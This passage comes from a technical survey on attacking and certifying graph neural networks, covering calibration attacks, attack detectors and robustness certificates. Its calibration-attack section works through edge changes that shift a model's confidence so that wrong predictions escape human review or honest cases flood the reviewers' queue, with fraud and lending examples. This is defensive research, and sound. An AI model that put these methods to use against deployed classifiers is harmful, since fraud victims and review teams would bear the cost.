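Defenders can reply that real attackers rarely know a model's weights, its training data and its defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything, and note that transfer attacks therefore remain relevant to security. By this standard, RGCN's original results and those of UAG and HU-GNN have some value. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues also used attackers without access to the model's weights, and the defences reduced the damage on average.

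Not knowing the target model hinders an attacker more in evasion than in poisoning. For evasion on Cora-ML, RGCN scores 0.28 against attacks planned on the GCN and 0.22 against attacks planned on RGCN itself. For poisoning, attacks planned on ProGNN, a different defence, left RGCN with a score of 0.12, almost as low as the 0.11 from attacks planned on RGCN.

This is why Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, and its designers can learn this without building their own attack. Passing is weaker evidence, since SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test without the graphs made to attack it, even though that attack reduced its score to 0.02.

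Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the method is published. An attacker who guesses that a system uses RGCN can train a copy on similar data and plan the attack on that copy. Hou and colleagues tried something close to this with RUNG, planning attacks on one trained copy and applying them to another. These attacks were only slightly weaker than attacks planned on the target model itself.

The case for uncertainty-aware models is stronger when there is no attacker. Citation databases contain wrong links, and sensors and automatic matching produce false connections by accident. Experiments with random edges represent these accidental errors more realistically than deliberate attacks do. RGCN, UAG and HU-GNN all did better than a GCN in those experiments, although the artificial errors were spread at random, and real ones may cluster around particular nodes.

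## Attacks aimed at the confidence score

In a calibration attack, the attacker changes the model's confidence but not its predicted label. Accuracy stays the same, so someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack. *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical images, warns that a model can keep giving correct answers while its confidence becomes arbitrarily too high or too low.

### Why someone would leave the label alone

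Systems often act automatically on predictions whose confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person to check. An attacker can raise the confidence of a wrong prediction so that the system acts on it unchecked, or lower the confidence of correct predictions so that they fill the reviewers' queue.

In the running example, three messages of +2 give class A a confidence of 0.88, and adding two links that carry −6 each flips the label. Adding a single link that carries −2 instead lowers the mean to 1 and the confidence to 0.73. The label is still A, but if people review every prediction with confidence below 0.75, they now have to review this one. An attack can also create false certainty. Suppose the model wrongly predicts A for another node, whose three messages average 0.5. Its confidence is 0.62, so a person would check it. Adding two links that carry +6 each raises the mean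 to 2.7 and the confidence to 0.94, so nobody reviews the wrong label.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender could make the model more confident in applicants who will default. Dang and colleagues describe a case of false doubt, in which a fraudster links an account to both fraudulent and legitimate users. The account's fraud score drops from 99% to 60%, too low for an automatic response, so the bank reacts later and spends more on manual review.

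*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes attacks with a broader aim of making a model useless to the people or software that rely on its output, whether or not its predictions are right. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution can attack its own model, lowering the model's confidence for chosen groups of people so that refusing to decide their cases looks like caution.

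### Earlier attacks outside graphs

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four models that output Dirichlet counts, including the Posterior Network on which GPN is based. They first ran ordinary attacks that change the label, and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure whether the models were less certain about the altered images than the clean ones. With equal numbers of altered and clean images, guessing scores about 50% and the worst possible ranking about 31%. On small CIFAR-10 photographs, the Posterior Network scored 67% under a weak attack and 31% under the strongest, which means it was more certain about nearly all the strongly altered images than about the clean ones.

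The Posterior Network scored 82% at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar pictures of house numbers. Attacks on its uncertainty estimate lowered the score to 22% when they made familiar images look unfamiliar, and to 23% when they made unfamiliar images look familiar. Training on attacked examples made the models more robust on one kind of image but less robust on the other.

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the ranking of predictions by confidence. Their method lowers the confidence of correct predictions, raises that of wrong ones, and takes a smaller step whenever the predicted label would change. On ImageNet, one network kept its accuracy of 77.7%, but almost all of the 20% of predictions with the highest confidence were wrong. Anyone who reviewed only the least confident predictions would have checked mostly correct ones.

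Combining several predictions gave limited protection. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every possible share of predictions accepted. An attack designed using similar networks raised this average from 7.0% to 43.7% for a single network and from 6.4% to 27.9% for an ensemble of five. Monte Carlo dropout helped slightly. For SelectiveNet, a network trained to reject doubtful images, the error rate on accepted images rose from 0.7% to 8.3%. The attack needs the true labels, though a good substitute model could supply most of them.

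*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested attacks that lower a model's confidence, attacks that raise it, and a combined attack that lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. On an image classifier with 88.1% accuracy, the ECE rose from 5.2% to 54.0% when the attack lowered confidence, to 12.4% when it raised confidence, and to 60.6% under the combined attack. Lowering confidence also took fewer queries to the model. For images with a confidence near 90%, a ten-point decrease took 8.5 queries on average, compared with 36.5 for a ten-point increase.

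These attacks were harder to detect than ordinary ones, partly because they never cross the boundary between classes. One detector's AUC-ROC fell from 90% on ordinary attacks to 54% on attacks that lowered the model's confidence. Obadinma and colleagues proposed two defences, but found that serious miscalibration remained. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) applies the same kind of attack to models that answer questions about images, changing the confidence of each answer but not the answer itself.

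### Lowering a GNN's confidence

Dang and colleagues extended calibration attacks to graphs with a method called UGCA. Their attacker knows the model's gradients and confidence scores but can change only edges at the target node, much as a fraudster can create transactions only from accounts they control. They attacked a GCN trained on 60% of the nodes and combined with each of nine calibration methods.

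For forced certainty, the attack minimizes

$$1-p_{\hat y}$$

where $p_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the predicted class. For forced doubt with C classes, it minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k\log(C\,p_k)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and a uniform distribution, so minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing entropy. In both cases, the predicted label must not change.

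Obadinma and colleagues had instead minimized the gap between the top two probabilities. With seven classes, that gap is already zero when two classes have a probability of 0.5 each, whereas the entropy objective continues to move the probability of every class towards 0.14.

Keeping the label fixed is harder on a graph than on an image, because an edge cannot be added in small steps. In the running example, one link carrying −6 takes the node from 0.88 to a tie. FGA, a gradient attack adapted to this task, succeeded on 76 of 100 nodes, while UGCA succeeded on all 100. UGCA lowered confidence by 0.364 on average, compared with 0.285 for FGA and 0.237 for random edge flips at the target. Even random flips can therefore greatly lower a GCN's confidence, in this case by almost two thirds as much as UGCA.

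The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) when UGCA forces the model to be less confident. Vector scaling adjusts each class's logit separately, matrix scaling also lets the logits affect one another, and ensemble temperature scaling combines several versions of the prediction. SimCalib uses similarities between nodes.

| Calibration method | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PubMed | OGB-arXiv |
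|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 8.9% | 6.9% | 10.0% | 13.5% | 1.6% |
| Vector scaling | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.2% | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Matrix scaling | 7.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 9.6% | 7.1% | 7.9% | 16.2% | 1.9% |
| CaGCN | 10.8% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 15.2% | 2.1% |
| GATS | 12.5% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 15.1% | 1.8% |
| SimCalib | 12.4% | 7.7% | 11.3% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
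| GETS | 6.6% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 1.8% |
| DCGC | 2.8% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 1.1% |

DCGC, which learns new edge weights before calibrating, had the lowest ECE on all eight graphs in the study. Dang and colleagues conclude that calibration methods should use the graph. Their results support this for DCGC, but CaGCN and GATS also use the graph, and both had a higher ECE than scaling with a single temperature on every graph with a reported result.

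The ECE values are surprisingly small given the drop in confidence. Ordinary ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence, so if every test node lost 0.364 of its confidence and kept its label, a well-calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 36%. The reported values may be class-wise ECE, which the paper uses in its proofs and which averages the error over all classes. The same drop would then produce an error of about 2 × 0.364/7, or 10%, on Cora, which has seven classes, and about 2% on OGB-arXiv, which has 40. Both are close to the values in the table. If this explanation is right, the low values for OGB-arXiv mostly reflect its many classes and don't show that its confidence scores are safer.

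Confidence scores may still be useful after an attack raises ECE. If the attack lowers every node's confidence by a similar amount, the ranking of nodes by confidence may stay the same. UGCA's tests measure ECE but not this ranking.

### Raising a GNN's confidence

Forced certainty did less damage. The table shows the ECE before and after the attack for the five calibration methods in this test.

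| Calibration method | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 4.5% → 7.0% | 1.6% → 3.3% | 4.7% → 4.1% | 5.5% → 6.2% |
| Vector scaling | 2.9% → 5.7% | 1.6% → 3.1% | 4.0% → 6.4% | 4.2% → 7.5% |
| Matrix scaling | 5.2% → 6.6% | 2.3% → 4.0% | 3.2% → 3.1% | 1.0% → 4.2% |
| CaGCN | 1.9% → 5.3% | 1.9% → 3.3% | 3.4% → 6.1% | 13.0% → 8.8% |
| DCGC | 4.7% → 4.1% | 1.8% → 1.8% | 5.4% → 3.9% | 5.5% → 4.5% |

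The ECE rose in 13 of the 20 cases. With DCGC it fell on three graphs and stayed level on the fourth. An attack that raises the confidence of an underconfident model can lower its ECE by bringing confidence closer to accuracy, so the DCGC results may not show strong resistance to attack. Obadinma and colleagues saw this effect with an image classifier that was 96.1% accurate. Their attack raised its average confidence from 82.5% to 88.1%, and its ECE fell from 13.7% to 8.1%. GNNs tend to be underconfident on citation graphs, and they may remain somewhat underconfident after calibration.

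If underconfidence explains DCGC's results, forced doubt should raise its ECE. It raised the ECE slightly on Citeseer, from 5.4% to 5.8%, and on PubMed, from 5.5% to 6.5%. On Cora, however, the ECE fell after both attacks, to 4.1% under forced certainty and 2.8% under forced doubt. DCGC's confidence may barely have changed there, perhaps because its learned edge weights reduced the influence of the added edges. With only about 340 test nodes, the result may also be partly due to chance. Dang and colleagues describe no attack tailored to DCGC's reweighting, so an adaptive attack might do more damage.

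The published algorithm raises another doubt about these results. It checks whether a label has changed by comparing the prediction with the node's true class, but the text describes a comparison with the original prediction. If implemented as written, the algorithm would push a misclassified node towards its true class, so it would not test the most dangerous use of forced certainty, which is to make a wrong prediction look safe.

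Edge changes don't always harm calibration. Tae and colleagues altered edges at random and refitted the temperatures each time. With half the edges altered, the ECE of their HoTS method changed by less than one percentage point on Cora. On Chameleon and Squirrel, calibration improved because the random changes weakened neighbours' tendency to differ. However, refitting needs labelled nodes from the altered graph, and a defender who doesn't know about an attack has no reason to refit.

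### Are more accurate models more vulnerable?

Dang and colleagues present a theorem according to which more accurate models are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. For a model with accuracy $a$ and K classes, they give the ECE after an ideal attack as

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{doubt}}=a-\frac1K,\qquad \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{certainty}}=\frac{(K-2)\,a+1}{K}$$

The formula for doubt is correct for ordinary ECE. An ideal attack lowers every confidence to 1/K, or just above it to keep the predicted label unchanged. All predictions then fall into one bin with accuracy $a$ and confidence 1/K. A more accurate model has more correct predictions for the attacker to cast doubt on.

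The formula for certainty cannot be correct. A model that is always right with confidence 1 has no calibration error, but the formula gives it an error of (K − 1)/K, or 86% with seven classes.

The proof calculates accuracy incorrectly. For each class k, class-wise ECE sorts all nodes into bins by their probability for that class. The paper defines a bin's accuracy as the share of its nodes that belong to k. Once every prediction is forced to full certainty, all nodes predicted to be in other classes have probability 0 for k and share one bin. That bin's accuracy should be the share of its nodes that belong to k, which are the ones the model missed. The proof instead counts the nodes that the model correctly assigned to other classes. A class B node correctly labelled B therefore adds to the error for class A, even though its probability of 0 for A is correct.

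With the paper's own definition, each misclassified node counts twice, once for its true class and once for its predicted class:

$$\text{class-wise ECE}_{\text{certainty}}=\frac{2(1-a)}{K},\qquad \text{ordinary ECE}_{\text{certainty}}=1-a$$

Both fall as accuracy rises. The table compares the formulas for seven classes.

| Accuracy | Forced doubt, ordinary ECE | Forced certainty, published formula | Forced certainty, ordinary ECE | Forced certainty, class-wise ECE |
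|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 71% | 20% | 6% |
| 90% | 76% | 79% | 10% | 3% |
| 100% | 86% | 86% | 0% | 0% |

Obadinma and colleagues' measurements agree with the corrected formula. Forced certainty raised the average confidence of their 100-class classifier, which was 88.1% accurate, to 99.6%. The ECE was 12.4%, close to the error rate of 11.9%, whereas the published formula would give 87%. They also point out that forced certainty does more harm to less accurate models.

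The proof for forced doubt also departs from the definition. If the model assigns every class probability 1/K and all classes are equally common, each probability matches how often its class occurs, so class-wise ECE is zero. The result $a-1/K$ therefore holds only for ordinary ECE.

Dang and colleagues also infer that, at the same accuracy, a model with more classes is more vulnerable. This is true of ordinary ECE under forced doubt. Under forced certainty, the number of classes doesn't affect ordinary ECE, and more classes lower class-wise ECE.

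An attacker who knows which predictions are wrong can do the most damage by combining the two attacks. Obadinma and colleagues show that the ECE of a model with accuracy $a$ and $K$ classes can then reach $1-a/K$, which is 87% for seven classes and 90% accuracy. Higher accuracy lowers this limit only slightly.

### Models that pass uncertainty between nodes

No published calibration attack appears to target a GNN that passes variances or evidence counts between nodes. UGCA targeted an ordinary GCN. *EvA* (2025) comes closer by attacking conformal prediction on graphs, which gives each node a set of possible classes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The attack changes edges so that the sets miss the true class more often. With a different objective, it can overstate uncertainty by making the sets too large to be useful.

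An attacker might manipulate the uncertainty in other models by exploiting their rules for combining messages. In the running example, GPN's averaged counts were (5, 1) before any attack. If the attacker links the target to two nodes that have almost no evidence, the counts fall to (3.4, 1), so epistemic uncertainty rises while the label stays A. Linking the target instead to two nodes with 20 counts each for class A would raise the counts to (11.4, 1) and make epistemic uncertainty much lower.

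Averaging independent Gaussians has the same weakness. Adding two messages with mean +2 lowers the target's variance from 0.33 to 0.20 if each message has variance 1, but raises it to 2.12 if each has variance 25. The target's mean and label are the same in both cases. The attacker only needs to find suitable nodes in the graph.

### Detecting attacked nodes

A defender can look for attacked nodes instead of relying on the model's confidence. False edges that flip a node's label usually give it two groups of neighbours that support different classes. In the running example, the variance among the neighbours' messages rises from 0 to 16. *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses this disagreement in a detector called DETECTA.

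DETECTA trains a GCN without nonlinear functions on the altered graph and estimates class probabilities for each neighbour. It refines these probabilities with short random walks, because message passing makes neighbours look more alike. It then measures how much the neighbours disagree, mainly along the direction in which they differ most, since an attacker tends to push towards a single wrong class.

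The test measured how well the detector ranked attacked nodes above normal ones. These are the AUC-ROC scores for the version that compares neighbours by similarity:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack on the target's own edges | 93.9% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| DICE | 74.9% | 76.2% | 82.5% |
| Metattack | 69.9% | 79.7% | 83.2% |
| Nettack on more distant edges | 66.2% | 72.1% | 65.1% |

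The average was 84.8% across four graphs and five attacks, excluding the distant version of Nettack, compared with 78.6% for the best earlier detector. Attacks on more distant edges are harder to detect because they leave the target's own neighbourhood unchanged.

Even a high score can mean many false alarms, because attacked nodes are rare. The targeted tests used 40 targets in the Cora graph, which had 2,485 nodes. A score of 94% roughly allows a threshold that catches 80% of the targets and wrongly flags 10% of the other nodes. That threshold would flag 32 attacked nodes and about 245 normal ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be real.

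None of these attacks tried to avoid DETECTA. An attacker could choose neighbours that disagree less, or add so many false edges that the genuine neighbours become a small minority. With 20 false neighbours and two genuine ones, the variance in the running example drops from 16 to about 5. Forced certainty may cause no disagreement, because its added neighbours support the class the model already predicts. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* cites similar failures outside graphs, where attacks that also lowered the reported uncertainty easily bypassed detectors based on it.

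Tests with random noise are easier to pass than deliberate attacks. When Fuchsgruber and colleagues replaced only part of a node's features with noise, GEBM still detected the change reliably, while a GCN's softmax and plain energy scores became overconfident. They did not choose the noise to fool GEBM, so the result is only weak evidence of how its score would hold up against an attack.

### Referring doubtful nodes to people

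*Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option* (Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) builds referral into the GNN itself, so that it can decline to classify a node when its uncertainty is high. One version sets a penalty for declining, and another aims to classify a chosen share of the nodes. The paper tests the method on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, and on a graph of legal cases linked by citations.

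An attacker can exploit either type of rule. Suppose reviewers can check 100 accounts a day, and 80 normally fall below the confidence threshold. If an attacker pushes another 400 honest accounts below it, the queue grows to 480. If the reviewers choose at random, a fraudulent account in the queue now has a 21% chance of being checked that day. Always reviewing the 100 least confident accounts keeps the workload steady, but the 400 honest accounts could take up all 100 reviews.

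A defence for such a system must protect both the label and the decision to refer a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) proposes one, SARD, for non-graph systems that choose which cases to pass to experts. The paper's attacks severely reduced the performance of existing systems, but SARD kept performance high under the same attacks. A version for graphs would also have to handle an attacker who changes the model's confidence about one account by linking other accounts to it.

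## Mathematical guarantees from propagated uncertainty

Attacks give a lower bound on the number of vulnerable nodes, and certificates give an upper bound. If an attack changes the predicted labels of 30 out of 100 nodes, and a certificate proves that the labels of 50 others cannot change within the same budget, then between 30 and 50 nodes are vulnerable. A certificate guarantees only that a predicted label stays the same, so the label may still be wrong.

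Chernikova and colleagues derive a certificate directly from the means and variances that pass through a GNN. The certificate covers small changes to features. Other methods can also cover changes to edges, but most of them do not propagate variances.

### From a mean and a variance to a safe distance

Propagating the feature noise through the network gives a mean and a covariance matrix for each node's logits. The margin between the true class's logit and the logit of another class $y$ has mean $\mu$, the difference between the two logits' means. Its variance $s^2$ is the sum of the two logits' variances minus twice their covariance.

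Cantelli's inequality limits how often the noise alone can make this margin small. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the probability that the margin is $t$ or less, for any $t$ below $\mu$, is at most

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+(\mu-t)^2}$$

The network's Lipschitz constant $C$ limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input. If an attacker moves the features by an L2 (straight-line) distance ε, the logits move by at most $C\varepsilon$, and the margin between two of them changes by at most $\sqrt2\,C\varepsilon$. The attack can therefore succeed only if the original margin was no larger than this bound.

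Setting $t=\sqrt2\,C\varepsilon$ and allowing a failure probability of $\delta_y$ for class $y$ gives

$$\varepsilon_y=\frac{\mu-s\sqrt{(1-\delta_y)/\delta_y}}{\sqrt2\,C}$$

The smallest of these distances over all other classes is the node's certified radius. Any feature change smaller than this radius leaves the label correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the feature noise, where $\delta$ is the sum of the $\delta_y$. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the noisy features before changing them.

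Chernikova and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and divide it equally among the classes. With seven classes, the square root is 11.8, so the mean margin must exceed 11.8 standard deviations for the node to get any certificate. If the margin were Gaussian, 2.5 standard deviations would be enough. If the mean margin is 3, its standard deviation is 0.1 and $C$ is 507, the value for one of their Cora networks, the certified radius is (3 − 1.18)/717, or about 0.0025.

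A larger variance always makes the radius smaller. With no noise, the formula reduces to $\mu/(\sqrt2\,C)$, a certificate that does not require propagated uncertainty. Propagating the variance accounts for noise in the features, but it does not make the network harder to attack.

### How many nodes get a certificate

Chernikova and colleagues tested two- and three-layer GCNs on Cora, Citeseer, Chameleon, Squirrel, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin. A full covariance matrix for Citeseer's original features would have needed about 600 terabytes, so they compressed each node's features to five numbers. They gave each number Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5% of its size and tried to certify only correctly classified nodes.

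The comparison method is Gaussian smoothing (Cohen et al., 2019), which here classifies 10,000 noisy copies of the features and returns the majority answer. The moment-based results below use the second-order, layer-by-layer approximation. GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

| Three-layer network | Certified from moments | Average radius | Certified by smoothing | Average radius | Lipschitz constant |
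|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GELU | 90% | 0.0129 | 100% | 0.0720 | 97 |
| Cora, ReLU | 72% | 0.0042 | 100% | 0.0671 | 507 |
| Cora, sigmoid | 57% | 0.0001 | 99% | 0.0652 | 46,994 |
| Chameleon, GELU | 9% | 0.00000001 | 96% | 0.0217 | 105,156,296 |

On average across all graphs and networks, the moment-based method certified 49% to 56% of the nodes, depending on how it approximated the moments, while smoothing certified 99%. The Lipschitz constant explains much of the difference in radius. Chernikova and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the worst cases of all the layers, although there may be no single input that is the worst case for every layer. Smoothing doesn't need this constant, because its radius depends on the amount of added noise and on how consistently the network classifies the noisy copies.

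The two methods don't certify the same classifier, since smoothing certifies the majority answer rather than the original network's. The moment-based method is sometimes faster. On Cora with ReLU, smoothing took 607 seconds, while the moment-based method took 56 seconds with a first-order expansion of the whole network and certified the same 72%. Its layer-by-layer version took 3,504 seconds.

#### What errors in the moments do to the proof

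The theorem assumes that $\mu$ and $s$ are correct, but the experiments use approximations, and the formula does not account for their errors. On Wisconsin, with a two-layer network and tanh activation, first-order moments certified 60% of the nodes, second-order moments 42%, and moments estimated from random samples 50%. If the sampled moments are close to the truth, the first-order method certified at least 10% of the nodes without justification. On Cora, the methods agreed to within two percentage points, so the problem varies between datasets.

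In the example with a radius of 0.0025, a true standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would reduce the radius to 0.0009, and one of 0.26 would remove the certificate. A proven limit on the approximation error would make the proof valid, because the radius could then be calculated from the lowest possible mean and the highest possible standard deviation. Without that limit, the calculated radius is only an estimate of what can be guaranteed.

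#### Why added edges fall outside it

The means, the variances and the proof all use a fixed graph. In the running example, two false edges flip the target's label to a wrong one without any change to the features, so no feature radius, however large, rules out this attack.

### Majority votes over random graphs

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) defines a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the original model most often assigns to randomly altered copies of the input. The guarantees from randomised smoothing can cover changes to a graph's edges if the copies differ in their edges.

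In a simple version of the guarantee, each edge is deleted from each copy independently with probability $p$, and an attacker has added $k$ false edges. With probability $p^k$, all the false edges are deleted, leaving a copy that the clean graph could have produced. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share $1-p^k$ of the votes, and cannot change the label if the leading class's vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2(1-p^k)$.

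In the running example, every copy of the clean graph votes for class A, so the lead is 1. The table shows the largest number of false edges for which this argument still holds, and how often a node with four neighbours, the average in Cora, loses all four.

| Deletion probability | False edges tolerated | Chance of losing all four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 41% |
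| 0.9 | 6 | 66% |

A stronger guarantee requires deleting more edges, including genuine ones. As $p$ approaches 1, the model becomes the perceptron that ignores the edges, which has a perfect certificate but low accuracy.

To cover deleted edges, the copies must also add edges at random. Additions need a much smaller probability than deletions because real graphs are sparse. Cora has about 5,400 edges among 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so changing every pair with probability 1% would delete about 54 edges and add about 36,600. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* accounts for this sparsity. It estimates the vote shares from a sample, so each certificate requires classifying many copies and holds only with a chosen probability.

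#### Attackers who control whole nodes

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) addresses an attacker who controls some nodes and can change their features in any way. The method deletes random edges and hides the features of random nodes, then calculates the probability that anything from the attacker's nodes reaches the target.

Suppose the method deletes each edge with probability 0.6 and hides each node's features with probability 0.5. A direct neighbour's features then reach the target with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The features of a node two steps away, with only one path to the target, reach it with probability 0.08. By the same reasoning as before, changing the direct neighbour's features cannot change the target's predicted label if the vote lead exceeds 0.4. For the distant node, the lead only has to exceed 0.16. This guarantee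 holds for feature changes of any size, so it is much stronger than one limited to a small L2 radius. It also accounts for the graph's structure, since attackers farther away have less influence.

#### Many nodes at once, and poisoned training data

Certifying each node separately assumes that the attacker can choose a different altered graph for each one. A real attacker has to choose one graph for all of them, and a changed edge that harms one node may be too far away to affect another. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses both facts to bound the damage to all predictions together, with separate budgets for adding and deleting edges and features. It proves that this bound is the best possible given only the parts of the graph each prediction depends on and the smoothed classifier's votes.

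These certificates concern changes made after training. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers false labels and edges in the training data. Its method splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. If each label affects only one model, changing a label changes at most one vote. With 35 votes for one class and 10 for the next, changing 12 labels cannot change the result, since the vote would still be at least 23 to 22. Edges are harder to separate because message passing can carry the effect of one edge to many nodes.

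### Enclosing every possible output

*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff) uses reachability analysis. The user gives a range for each feature and a list of edges that may or may not exist, and the method calculates a region that contains every output the network could produce from those inputs. If no point in the region corresponds to a wrong label, the label is proven safe. Unlike a guarantee from smoothing, this proof has no failure probability and applies to the original network.

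The calculation replaces each uncertain edge with a weight anywhere between 0 and 1. In the running example, with weights $a$ and $b$ for the two uncertain edges, the target's mean is

$$\frac{6-6a-6b}{3+a+b}$$

The true range, −1.2 to 2, includes wrong labels, so the method correctly gives no certificate. For the node with 20 original neighbours, the range is 1.3 to 2, so the label is safe.

A cruder method would calculate ranges for the numerator and denominator separately. For the first node, that gives −6 to 6 divided by 3 to 5, or a range of −2 to 2, which is too wide because it ignores that the same edges appear in both. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Ladner and colleagues avoid them with polynomial zonotopes, sets described by polynomials whose variables track which uncertain edge caused which change. They enclose the activation functions and the link-count weights with polynomials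 plus an error range. The moment-based certificate has no such bound on its approximation error.

Message weights depend on how many links each node has, so uncertainty about one edge also makes the weights on other edges uncertain. In a triangle, each node gives every neighbour's message a weight of 0.33. Removing the edge between nodes 1 and 3 raises the weight between nodes 1 and 2 to 0.41, although the edge between them hasn't changed.

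Checking each possible graph separately takes $2^k$ checks for $k$ uncertain edges. The computation for the enclosure grows only polynomially in $k$, and with nine uncertain edges the enclosure cut verification time by 96%. But the exponent rises with the number of message-passing steps, and the number of terms in the enclosure's description grows roughly as $k^6$ for two steps and $k^9$ for three. Merging terms limits this growth but makes the enclosure looser.

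Ladner and colleagues tested the method on Cora and on two collections of small graphs, Enzymes and Proteins, with up to 5% of the edges uncertain. They report high verification rates on Cora, where they assumed the features were exact. They verified more graphs in Proteins than in Enzymes, although the Proteins graphs can be larger. Labels in Proteins may be easier to preserve because it has only two classes, while Enzymes has six. On Cora, discarding nodes that could no longer affect the target made verification up to seven times faster.

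The main limitation is the preset list of edges. It suits an attacker who can cut a few known power lines, the example Ladner and colleagues give, but not a fraudster who can choose any two of millions of possible links. Covering the fraudster would require listing every possible link, and the method would then also allow all of them to appear at once. A failed verification is also inconclusive, because the region may contain outputs that no real graph produces.

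### A set of classes with guaranteed coverage

The certificates so far guarantee that a label stays the same. Conformal prediction addresses overconfidence more directly, because it gives each node a set of possible classes and guarantees how often these sets contain the true class. The method needs a calibration set of labelled nodes that the model did not use in training. Each calibration node's score is the probability the model gives to its true class, and the user finds the threshold that about 10% of these scores fall below. A new node's set then contains every class whose probability reaches the threshold. On average, the sets contain the true class at least 90% of the time.

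The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new node with any calibration node would not change the probabilities. The new node is then equally likely to have any rank among the scores, so it has about a 10% chance of being among the lowest 10%. *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives conditions under which this works for GNNs, even though the nodes exchange messages. The paper leaves graphs with non-random splits for future work.

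#### What an attack does to exchangeability

An attacker picks a node and lowers its true class's score, so that score's rank is no longer random. Suppose a class needs a probability of at least 0.2 to be in the set. In the running example, the true class, A, has probability 0.88 before the attack and class B has 0.12, so the set is {A}. Two false edges flip the predicted label but leave A with probability 0.23, so the set becomes {A, B}. It still contains the true class, and its two classes indicate doubt. A third false edge lowers A's probability to 0.12, so the set becomes {B}.

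On a graph, the false edges may also reach calibration nodes, so changing an edge can shift the calibration scores, and with them the threshold, as well as the target's score. *EvA* notes that this makes the attack more complicated than on images, where lowering the true class's score is enough.

The guarantee also applies only to average coverage across nodes. If an attacker changes the prediction sets of just 40 out of 1,000 nodes, average coverage falls by at most four percentage points, but coverage among those 40 could fall to zero.

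#### Robust sets

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) restores the guarantee by making the sets larger. For each class, the method calculates the highest score the class could have had before an attack within the budget, and includes the class if that score reaches the threshold. The larger set therefore contains every class that would have been in the set before the attack.

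Zargarbashi and colleagues obtain these limits from randomised smoothing, with separate budgets for added and deleted entries in binary data such as graphs. Earlier work used only the average score over random copies of the input. They use the whole distribution of scores, which gives tighter limits and smaller prediction sets. For evasion attacks, their sets were better than the earlier method's on every measure and dataset they tested. The method still has to classify many random copies, but they reduce the computation by calculating limits for the calibration points instead of for every new point. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) simplifies the method further by using only one yes-or-no certificate.

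They also handle attacks on the calibration set. Suppose the threshold is the tenth-lowest of 100 calibration scores, and an attacker may have altered any three. The seventh-lowest observed score can't be higher than the original threshold, so using it as the new threshold keeps the guarantee. If the attacker can move each score only by a limited amount, an optimisation program finds a less cautious threshold.

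The user can combine the protections for new nodes and calibration nodes, and attacks on edges may require both. One false edge next to a hub could change the scores of many calibration nodes, but the poisoning guarantee covers only up to a fixed number of altered ones. Raising that limit far enough would lower the threshold until most prediction sets contained every class, leaving the guarantee valid but useless for choosing between classes.

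### Gaussian distributions over the weights

PAC-Bayesian bounds also use Gaussian distributions, but to put an upper limit on how often a model will be wrong on new data from the same source as its training data. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bound for GNNs that classify whole graphs under attack.

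The proof depends on how much the output would change if Gaussian noise were added to the trained weights. If the output would barely change, the model does not depend on exact weight values and is less likely to have memorised its training data. In use, the model keeps its weights fixed, makes one prediction per graph and passes no variance along any edge. The Gaussians in the moment-based certificate instead describe the features of particular nodes and propagate along the edges.

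In the standard theorem for unattacked data, the error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples with a small margin plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}+\ln(8m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}$$

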